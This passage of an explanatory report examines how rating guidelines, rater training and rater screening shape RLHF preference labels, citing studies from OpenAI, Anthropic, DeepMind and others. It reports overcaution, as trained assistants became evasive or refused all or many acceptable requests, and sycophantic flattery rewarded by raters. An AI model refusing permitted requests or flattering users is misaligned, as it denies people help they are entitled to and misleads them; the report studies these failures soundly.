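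Now suppose the raters follow the guidelines from the InstructGPT evaluations. Response A fails on truthfulness. The exception for a much more helpful response doesn't apply, because A is far more than slightly untruthful and its advice would cost the shopkeeper 4% of the price of every item. The raters therefore choose Response B and treat its curtness as a minor fault.

Under the priority order OpenAI used for the training labels, the outcome depends more on how raters define helpfulness. If they take it to mean solving the user's problem, B still wins. But a rater who takes it to mean being supportive can choose A and believe the guidelines put supportiveness first.

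Neither version gets the rater to do the arithmetic. An instruction to check any calculation before choosing would address this, as would a worked example containing a confidently stated error. For harder questions, such as those about the hardest misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used, a rater may not be able to check the answer.

The reward model could also overcorrect and learn that curtness is good if many of the pairs look like this one. The best answer here would be both right and friendly, but raters who can only compare A and B have no way to ask for it. Bai and colleagues' partial solution was to let some raters edit a response. They recorded the edited version as better than the original, so a rater could have rewritten B in a kinder tone and taught the reward model to prefer that. They estimate that edits affected less than 10% of the data from the last phase of the project.

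### Teaching raters to judge as the researchers do

Ziegler and colleagues gave their raters very short instructions. For Reddit posts, they told raters that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the post. The researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons that they had labelled themselves. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, used these materials to teach a small group of trusted raters, then used items on which the group agreed to check a larger pool of freelancers.

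After training on 60,000 labels, Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the model copied because copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Some raters may also have looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers concluded that the raters had not been judging the kind of quality they had intended them to judge.

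A mishap in the same project suggests how closely a reward model can learn a single line of the instructions. In a task where raters chose the most cheerful continuation of a story, the researchers had told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A software bug then reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, evidently because the reward model had learned to score such text very low.

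For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues tried to reduce the gap between raters and researchers. They first made many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed their disagreements. They then drafted instructions for a larger group, had a small number of raters try the task to catch any remaining confusion, and added answers to common questions to the instructions.

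New raters began with paid practice on a shared set of summaries. On some items, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the reasons, a rater learns only that a choice was wrong and may guess wrongly why. During the main collection, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with individual raters by video. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a common pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the raters.

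They also changed the task so that each rater wrote down what the summary seemed to mean before reading the original post. Someone who has already read the post can fill in what a vague summary leaves out and not notice that it is vague. Writing an interpretation first revealed these ambiguities.

The two projects used the same kind of Reddit posts, which allows a rough comparison. Raters chose among four summaries in the first project and between two in the second, so the table also gives kappa values in brackets, assuming chance agreement of 25% and 50% respectively.

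| Project | Rater and researcher | Two raters | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, choice of four | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, choice of two | 77% (0.54) | 72% (0.44) | 73% (0.46) |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, as measured by kappa, so the second task was probably not much easier. The raters agreed with the researchers much more in the second project than in the first. In the first project, raters also agreed more with each other than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a standard of their own, though the margins of error leave some doubt.

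The improvement can't be attributed to teaching alone. Stiennon and colleagues also dismissed their weakest raters and collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to control. The 77% comes from summaries by a single model, and their estimate for all the training data is 73%. Discussion seems to help, since the researchers' agreement with each other reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This evidence is partly circular, because people tend to give the same label to an item they have just discussed.

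The InstructGPT project kept this approach, with an introduction for new raters, detailed written instructions and a shared chat room. Under the early guidelines, raters had to say whether a response was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

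Even carefully revised guidelines can contain mistakes. In OpenAI's published instructions for judging toxic text, raters had to score how naturally a response continued a passage on a scale from 0 to 2, but the descriptions that follow are for scores of 1, 4 and 7. The document later gives 2 as the score for a plausible continuation, which would be near the bottom of the longer scale. A rater who relied on the descriptions could have given a good continuation a 7 while another gave it a 2.

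Raters' standards can also change with experience. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries from an early model with human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often the model's summaries won would probably have meant that the raters' criteria had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. For the book summaries, OpenAI often had a second rater comment in detail on the first rater's work and gave the first a chance to reply.

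Developers still plan for a period of learning. Lambert describes a typical small contract for preference data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer and the supplier use the first weeks for calibration, and the developer expects to throw away a larger share of the early data than of the later data.

### When raters define the qualities themselves

Anthropic took a looser approach in its 2022 assistant project. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training techniques without prescribing what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and mostly let raters interpret the words themselves. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. Raters still received some guidance, including instructions with worked examples, and the researchers discussed difficult cases with a regular group of them on Slack.

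Raters and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. That is a kappa of roughly 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. But the raters were judging open-ended conversations, which vary much more than summaries of Reddit posts, and without a figure for agreement between the researchers, it is hard to say how much better anyone could have done. Having raters review each other's conversations also worked badly as a check. Raters who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the better response was harder to identify, so rewarding agreement would have pushed raters towards easy conversations.

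For harmlessness, the raters tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two responses. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, sorted their prompts into ten clusters and found that most raters took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. Some prompts had no obvious connection to harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forwards. None of the clusters concerns bad medical, legal or financial advice, though the data may contain some. Without a definition of harm, raters seem to have concentrated on the kinds that come to mind first.

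The raters also rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper. As a result, the trained assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. This was predictable, because the raters were asked only about harm and a response that says nothing is harmless. Anthropic later wanted the assistant to engage with harmful requests and explain why it was refusing, which guidelines could have asked raters to reward.

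Anthropic had a language model produce feedback by applying a written set of principles, instead of writing longer guidelines for people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that such principles are usually more specific than the instructions human raters receive. But a model still has to interpret the principles, and its interpretation depends on what it learned from its training text.

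Coyne also points out that most guidelines for human raters do not say whose standard to apply. A rater judging whether a response is harmful may not know whether to use a personal view, the company's policy or the standards of the wider community. Different raters may then answer different questions, and Coyne suggests that this partly explains why they often disagree. The paper does not test this idea experimentally, but the remedy is simple. A developer can ask which response best fits company policy, or whether most people would find a response offensive, depending on whose standard it thinks should count.

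### Asking about one quality at a time

An overall preference combines several judgements, and the label doesn't show how the rater weighed them. DeepMind tried separating them for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it. Among other things, the rules forbid threatening statements, claims to have feelings, and financial advice, though they allow answers to general questions about investment. Each rule was short and self-contained so that raters could understand it without reading the others. The team drew on published lists of harms and consulted a lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice. Some rules cover errors that raters might otherwise let pass, such as a chatbot's claim to have a body.

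In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and judged whether Sparrow had broken it. In another, raters chose the best of several responses. When a response came with evidence from the web, they first had to say whether the response was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. Asking these questions first encourages raters to look at the facts before they choose a favourite. All raters went through an interactive tutorial, and DeepMind checked whether they had understood the task.

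Glaese and colleagues trained one reward model on the overall preferences and another to estimate the probability that a response followed a given rule. At the time of use, Sparrow could generate eight responses and keep the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar r_{\text{pref}}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

The first factor compares the response's preference score with the average score. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ that the response followed each of the $n$ rules. A single likely violation lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If a response is certain to follow 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last one, the ordinary average is 0.96, while the geometric mean is 0.82.

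During reinforcement learning, the researchers instead divided the preference score and the average rule score by their standard deviations and added the two, together with automatic rewards for validity and conciseness. An improvement of one standard deviation in preference therefore counted as much as an equal improvement in rule-following, a weighting that is debatable but explicit.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in only 8% of conversations. When the researchers trained a model on the preference scores alone, people liked its responses much more, but it also broke more rules. The raters' choices evidently did not fully reflect the rules. Many of the people who chose between responses had never done the rule task, so Glaese and colleagues suggest they may have picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it. Compliance did not improve for some rules,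 including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters' well-being.

Even when asked about each rule separately, raters disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken it, and they often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported a claim. The researchers also acknowledge that the rules were incomplete. A rater who judges one rule at a time will not report a fault that no rule covers, so asking for an overall preference as well is useful for catching such faults.

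Another option is for raters to score each quality and for the developer to combine the scores with fixed weights:

$$S(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y),$$

where $s_k(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on quality $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that quality. The table applies this to the two answers to the shopkeeper, with invented scores from 0 to 4.

| | Response A, flattering and wrong | Response B, curt and right |
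|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 4 |
| Usefulness | 1 | 3 |
| Tone | 4 | 1 |
| Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Total with weights of 20%, 20% and 60% | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The raters gave the same scores in both cases, so which response ranks higher depends only on the weights. With separate scores, a developer who finds the model too flattering can reduce the weight of tone without collecting new labels, whereas with a single overall preference they would have to ask the raters again. But under any weighted sum, a high enough score for tone can make up for a false statement. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a different rule, such as rejecting every response that scores below 2 on accuracy.

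Scores can also be less reliable than comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that good raters used the scale differently, that many scores bunched around one or two values, and that raters adjusted their standards as the model changed. Clear descriptions of each score may reduce these problems. Stiennon and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 in their evaluations and described what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant for each quality. They also told raters to give no more than 5 for accuracy to any summary that included even a small detail absent from the post.

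*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from ratings often conflict with those from rankings, among both human and AI raters. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, one of the large public datasets that Lambert mentions, adds preferences to existing ratings. A developer with both ratings and preferences for the same responses can estimate how much weight raters give to each quality, much as Sharma and colleagues did with their 23 features, and compare the result with the priorities in the guidelines.

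## Experiments on whether guidelines improve ratings

Rating guidelines can change the labels raters give, raise agreement between raters, and improve the model trained on those labels, but any of these can happen without the others. Telling raters to always choose the shorter response, for example, would change many labels and bring agreement close to 100%, but a policy trained on those labels would be terse and often unhelpful. Most experiments on guidelines measure only labels or agreement, probably because training a separate model for each version of the guidelines is expensive.

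### Agreement under detailed instructions

The evidence that guidelines improve ratings is clearest for agreement between raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. A second group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech set out in detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

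| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Its values are very low for the groups without detailed guidelines because raters often agree by chance when one label is much more common than the other. The two columns together imply that one of the two labels made up about four-fifths of each group's total.

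The control group shows that the guidelines worked because they were detailed. Asking for an objective judgement and adding a short definition did no better than asking for a personal opinion. If the same holds for chatbot responses, raters who are told to prefer the "helpful" response and given a one- or two-line definition of the word may still judge by their own standards.

The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, and they recruited equal numbers of men and women to encourage disagreement. They compared raters only with each other, so the result doesn't show that the guidelines made the labels more accurate. They also didn't train a model.

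More recent work on rubrics, which list the criteria for a judgement, has also focused on agreement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares people with AI raters. Some raters used a holistic rubric, which combines all the criteria in one judgement, and others used an analytic rubric, which has a separate judgement for each criterion. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank items in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

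When people used the holistic rubric and AI raters used the analytic one, the best values in three comparisons were 0.40, 0.68 and 0.64. With the rubrics swapped, even the worst values were higher, at 0.54, 0.69 and 0.65. The rubric format clearly mattered in the first comparison but hardly mattered in the other two. Different people used each rubric, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

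### Agreement rates from different projects

Agreement rates from OpenAI and Anthropic can't show that OpenAI's more detailed guidelines improved ratings. The raters who labelled OpenAI's InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time.

The projects' agreement rates measure different things. Agreement between two raters depends on both raters' mistakes, while agreement between a rater and a researcher depends partly on how consistent the researcher is. In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, these two measures differed by five percentage points. The projects also recruited different people and gave them different tasks.

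The difficulty of the pairs could explain the whole gap. If the same raters, using the same guidelines, agree on 90% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, they will agree on 72.5% of a dataset in which half the pairs are easy, and on about 63% of one in which 23% are easy. To measure the guidelines' effect, a developer would need to assign raters at random to work with or without them on the same pairs, as Röttger and colleagues did with Twitter posts.

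### Errors that raters miss when told to look for them

Guidelines can also tell raters which faults to look for. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important.

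The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. Raters left to their own criteria therefore seem to give accuracy too little weight. Part of the difference may arise because the workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and noisier error marks correlate more weakly with the scores.

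In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They then asked crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, to mark specific errors and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 responses. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

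| Tone of the response | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The workers flagged errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing. But the gap for assertive responses is too large for sampling alone to explain.

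The instruction to look up facts may have had so little effect because workers spent little time on each pair of responses. They earned 60 pence per pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses, check both responses for a list of errors, and score them. Raters with better pay and more time might have followed the instruction. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with suitable incentives, but they did not test this.

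Asking raters about each quality separately did not make their judgements fully independent either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt and they had been told to judge each error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression early and that it affects their other judgements.

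The checklist may still have changed how raters scored the responses overall. Workers who checked for errors also gave an overall score, and these scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the separate group's scores did. The researchers take this as evidence that the checklist drew attention to the errors on it. But the same people gave both the error marks and the scores, so anyone who disliked a response could have marked it down on both, which would raise the correlation even if the checklist had no effect.

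### Biases that come from the instructions

Instructions can also create biases of their own. The best evidence comes from projects in which people wrote text instead of comparing responses. *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) examined conversations about films in which a person played a digital assistant. More than half the sentences in the assistants' guidelines contained a form of the word "like". The assistants used the word in their opening turn in 72% of conversations, and when they did, 58% of users repeated it in their first reply.

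This habit affected a model trained on the conversations to recognise statements of preference. The model's score fell from 79.1 to 73.8 when the researchers replaced "like" in the test sentences with equally clear phrases, such as "out of this world passionate about", and to 65.9 on comments from Reddit. Replacing some uses of "like" in the training data improved both results, so the wording was at least part of the problem.

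Hansen and Søgaard also looked at conversations about booking cinema tickets in which the assistants had one of two sets of guidelines. When the guidelines listed the film title before the city, the title came up first in 75% of conversations, compared with 57% when they listed the city first. Moving the name of the cinema made almost no difference, as it came up before the film title in 12% of conversations under one set of guidelines and 14% under the other. People apparently follow the order of their instructions only where they have no strong habit.

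Examples in guidelines can have a similar effect. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of them collections of questions written by crowd workers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one simple pattern of words, and about 61% of the workers' items repeated it. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the instructions.

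A small experiment supports the idea that the examples caused the repetition. Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with or without the examples. Of the questions about how long events last, 68% followed the pattern "how long" when the writers had seen examples and 38% when they had not. Of the questions about identifying the person or thing mentioned in a text, 32% asked for a name with examples and 8% without.

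These results don't transfer directly to preference labels, because a rater who picks one of two responses has no wording to copy. But raters could copy the pattern of winners in the worked examples. If the shorter response wins in every example, raters may conclude that shorter is better, even when the longer response contains something the user needs. Parmar and colleagues recommend drawing different examples for each worker from a large and varied pool. For rating guidelines, that would mean including some examples where the longer response wins and some where it loses.

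Missing instructions cause a different problem. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters in an OpenAI project favoured responses that referred users to a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The raters had a reasonable idea of a caring response, but their instructions did not tell them to consider where the user lived. Mu and colleagues give this as an illustration and do not report how many labels it affected.

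### Effects on a learned reward in a simple game

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran an experiment using a simple game on a grid. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could check both the participants' labels and what an algorithm learned from them.

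They tried to make people follow one of two standards. Partial return is the number of points earned along a path. Regret is the number of points that the moves on the path give up compared with the best possible play:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best total still available from position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the best total available after making move $a_t$ from there.

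The two standards, partial return and regret, can favor different paths. Suppose the goal is five moves away, so driving straight there earns 45 points. One path makes three moves towards the goal and has a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0. Another makes three moves away from it and collects two coins. This path has a higher partial return, −1, but it leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal and able to finish with at most 41 points, so the path's regret is 4.

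The researchers tested several ways of teaching a standard against a control group. In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, practised with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs. The researchers repeated this with a different game for the labelling. A simpler experiment changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The remaining experiment showed participants each path's partial return or regret, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true rewards.

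The researchers judged what the algorithm had learned by counting how often its rewards led to near-optimal play, meaning at least 90% of the way from random play to the best possible.

| Method | Standard | Participants (taught / control) | Labels moved towards the standard | Learned rewards against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value shown on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
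| Value shown on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Better |
| Different question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Different question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Better |

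The training worked as intended in most cases, but getting people to follow the intended rule more closely did not always improve the learned rewards. People trained to use partial return followed it more closely than the control group, yet the algorithm learned worse rewards from their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the true rewards from labels based on partial return.

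One source of the difficulty is that both paths in a pair have the same number of moves, so adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals equally and leaves the preference unchanged. The labels may therefore be the same whether the vehicle loses 1 point per move or gains 1 point per move. If it gained a point for every move, it would do best to drive around forever and never reach the goal. So even when raters follow their instructions perfectly, their labels can lack information that the algorithm needs.

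The reverse happened when participants trained in one game and labelled another. Those who had learned about regret did not follow it measurably more than the control group, but their labels led to better rewards. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them, and they did report more trouble concentrating. The control group was also already close to the regret standard, which left less room for training to have an effect.

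Some of these mismatches could be due to chance. The groups were small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test. Their tests on the labels also appear to treat each label as independent, although each person supplied up to 50, so the results may look more certain than they are.

A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned. Instead, the wording shifted their judgments significantly towards regret. A developer who rewrites a question for raters should check which standard the raters apply.

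It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. Most RLHF for language models compares single responses, and the two standards largely coincide when there is only one decision to judge. Also, the aim was to make people's choices fit the algorithm's assumptions, not to remove a shared bias such as sycophancy.

### Detailed guidelines and a model that refused too much

Mu and colleagues trained language models on labels from people who had detailed guidelines. The raters knew OpenAI's safety policy and had been labelling similar prompts for several months. They generated four responses to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. For a request the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal scored 7, a wordy one scored lower, and a response with forbidden content scored 1.

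The first model trained on these labels refused every acceptable request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced the fault to the choice of responses. The data contained too few low-scored refusals of acceptable requests, so the reward model had not learned that such refusals were bad. The result would have been the same even if every score had followed the guidelines. The researchers fixed the data and trained again. The table shows how human evaluators judged the new model and two others.

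| Training data | Responses without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness labels and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and automated rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The repaired model was very safe but still refused about 15% of acceptable requests. In the version with automated rules, Mu and colleagues broke the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and a weighted sum of the estimates became part of the reward. This version balanced safety and unnecessary refusals better, but it both replaced the human raters and changed the training method.

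Mu and colleagues had no group of raters working without guidelines, so we can't tell from their results whether the guidelines helped. But the results do show that experienced raters and detailed guidelines are not enough when the responses being compared include no examples of an important kind of mistake.

### Guidelines for AI raters

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ratings made with and without guidelines in *AIR*, but all their raters were AI models. The raters scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers turned each set of scores into preference pairs, then used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model on each set of pairs.

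In the simplest version, the AI rater scored one response at a time without guidelines. In the other versions, it saw two responses together with no guidelines, a short description of what each range of scores meant, or a checklist of questions about the particular prompt. With the checklist, the rater also had to give an explanation. The table shows the trained model's average score on five benchmarks. The model averaged 34.03 before this training.

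| AI rater and source of prompts | One response, no guidelines | Pair, no guidelines | Pair, guidelines | Pair, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ShareGPT | 43.45 | 41.47 | 41.30 | 40.33 |
| Qwen, ShareGPT | 43.42 | 41.27 | 41.79 | 40.81 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 42.66 | 41.34 | 41.35 | 40.51 |

For the UltraFeedback prompts, guidelines made practically no difference. The individual benchmark scores that He and colleagues report average 41.35 with guidelines and 41.34 without, the figures in the table above. The averages they print are 41.19 and 41.70, which would suggest that guidelines did some harm, but these don't match the individual scores. Across the three settings, guidelines helped once, hurt slightly once and made no difference once. The checklist version did worst each time, and scoring one response at a time did best.

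The guidelines were a weak test of what written instructions can do, because they described a score of 8 or 9 as "exceptional" and 4 or 5 as "adequate" but gave no advice on length, accuracy or flattery. The checklists may have been poor, since a small language model wrote them. Three of the five benchmarks use GPT models as judges, so a bias that the AI raters share with those judges could raise the trained model's score.

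There is little reason to expect people to react the same way as the AI raters. A large language model has already learned in training roughly what a good response looks like, whereas a new human rater may not know what the developer wants. People also get tired and skip instructions, unlike the AI raters in this experiment.

### What a trial with human raters would need

None of these experiments compares a language model trained on labels from human raters who were given guidelines with one trained on labels from a separate group who were not. Such experiments seem to be very rare, if any exist, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The evidence that guidelines for human raters produce better language models is therefore indirect.

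A useful trial would assign raters to two groups at random and give both groups the same pairs of responses. It would also need expert labels to reveal any bias that the guidelines introduced, and tests of the trained models for problems such as sycophancy and excessive length.

Such an experiment would also have to be large. Suppose guidelines reduce raters' preference for responses that agree with a user's false claim from 56% to 53%. In the earlier calculation of how training amplifies sycophancy, with a starting model that agrees 30% of the time and strong optimisation ($\beta = 10$), this would lower the trained policy's rate of agreement from 83% to 59%. But an 80% chance of detecting the change in the labels, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 4,300 independent labels per group. The groups in the grid-world training experiment supplied at most 500 each. A small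 trial could easily miss a change in the labels that would greatly reduce sycophancy after training.

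## Screening and removing unreliable raters

Guidelines only help if raters follow them, so developers also check raters and remove unreliable ones. They can test applicants before hiring them, mix test items into the work, or compare one rater's labels with other raters' labels. These checks are good at finding raters who guess, but much worse at finding raters who make the same mistake every time.

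### Entry tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

To choose raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidates from the freelance site Upwork and from Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses to the same prompts, and OpenAI checked how closely their flags and rankings matched its researchers'. They also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which OpenAI graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise such speech for many groups, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic group.

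OpenAI used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement with the researchers and an average of 6 out of 7 for the writing, and made the final choice by judgement. That was sensible, because a strict 75% cut-off would reject many good candidates. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, two researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so a typical researcher might have failed. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 50 comparisons, a candidate whose true agreement rate is 80% will score below 75% about 19% of the time, and one whose true rate is 70% will pass about 22% of the time.

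An entry test can reveal applicants who misunderstand the task or whose standards differ from the researchers', but not those who work carefully during the test and carelessly afterwards. It also favours applicants who share the researchers' biases. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other slightly less often than a later group who had not taken the test, so the test doesn't seem to have made them more uniform. But OpenAI was mainly looking for people who could recognise and handle sensitive content.

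Anthropic was much less selective about labels in its 2022 assistant project. It didn't remove anyone for low agreement, and it banned only a few workers whose data was very poor. Most of its raters came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it invited US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic read samples of their conversations and kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, because it guessed that people who write well also judge well. Writing is quick to check, but good writers may still prefer a false answer that is well written to a correction that is plainly worded.

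OpenAI's rule selects raters who tend to agree with its researchers, while Anthropic's allows more variety and probably more noise. Neither company compared models trained with and without its selection rule, so it is unclear which approach produces the better model.

### Checks during the work

Once raters have started, a developer can give them gold items, which experts or the designers have already labeled. These can expose guessing, misread guidelines, and biases that every rater shares. But a gold label can be wrong, and on a close call a rater may disagree with it for good reasons. Designers therefore tend to choose clear cases, but results on these are weak evidence of how someone judges difficult ones.

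Attention checks are gold items that anyone who reads them should get right, such as a response that answers a different prompt. They catch automated accounts and people who click without reading, but miss raters who read the text and judge it badly, as some of Hosking and colleagues' workers did.

Another option is to show a rater the same item twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 items in between so the rater doesn't remember the first answer. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 bill.

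When raters choose between two responses, 15 to 20 repeats per rater are only enough to find the worst raters, although that number has been described as enough for a reliable estimate. Suppose the developer requires a rater to make the same choice on at least 15 of 20 repeats. A rater who always guesses will pass about 2% of the time, but one who guesses on a fifth of items and is otherwise almost perfectly consistent will pass about 98% of the time.

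Rewording an item tests whether a rater reacts to the phrasing, provided both versions ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair. They reject pairing a question about whether a response is accurate with one about whether it is accurate and complete, because the second adds a criterion. The developer can find questions whose wording matters by showing the two versions to different raters, but has to show both versions to the same rater to find out whether that person is sensitive to wording. A rater who misunderstands "helpful" in the same way each time will still pass.

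Developers can also show raters the same two responses again in the opposite order. This catches raters who favour whichever response comes first, a bias that can't be detected by repeating the pair in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues define this check but don't report results from it.

The table shows how four imaginary raters would do. In the gold items, the better response is equally likely to come first or second.

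| Rater's habit | Gold items, longer response better in 80% | Gold items, longer response better in 50% | Repeated pair | Repeated pair, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the first response | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks the longer response | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A rater who always picks the longer response is consistent and can pass a 75% cut-off on gold items if the developer has chosen items in which the longer response is usually better. To catch this rater, the developer needs to include enough pairs in which the shorter response is better.

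Finally, a developer can compare raters' ordinary labels and remove raters who agree with the others too rarely. This requires no special test items, but several raters must label the same items. It can remove good raters when most raters share a bias. Suppose that eight of ten raters always pick the longer response, which is worse on 20% of items, and the other two always pick the better one. The eight match the majority every time and the two match it 80% of the time, so a cut-off of 85% removes the two good raters. Low agreement can also mean that a rater had harder items, as Anthropic found with people who discussed difficult topics, or that the rater's values differ from the majority's.

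### How many labels a developer has to check

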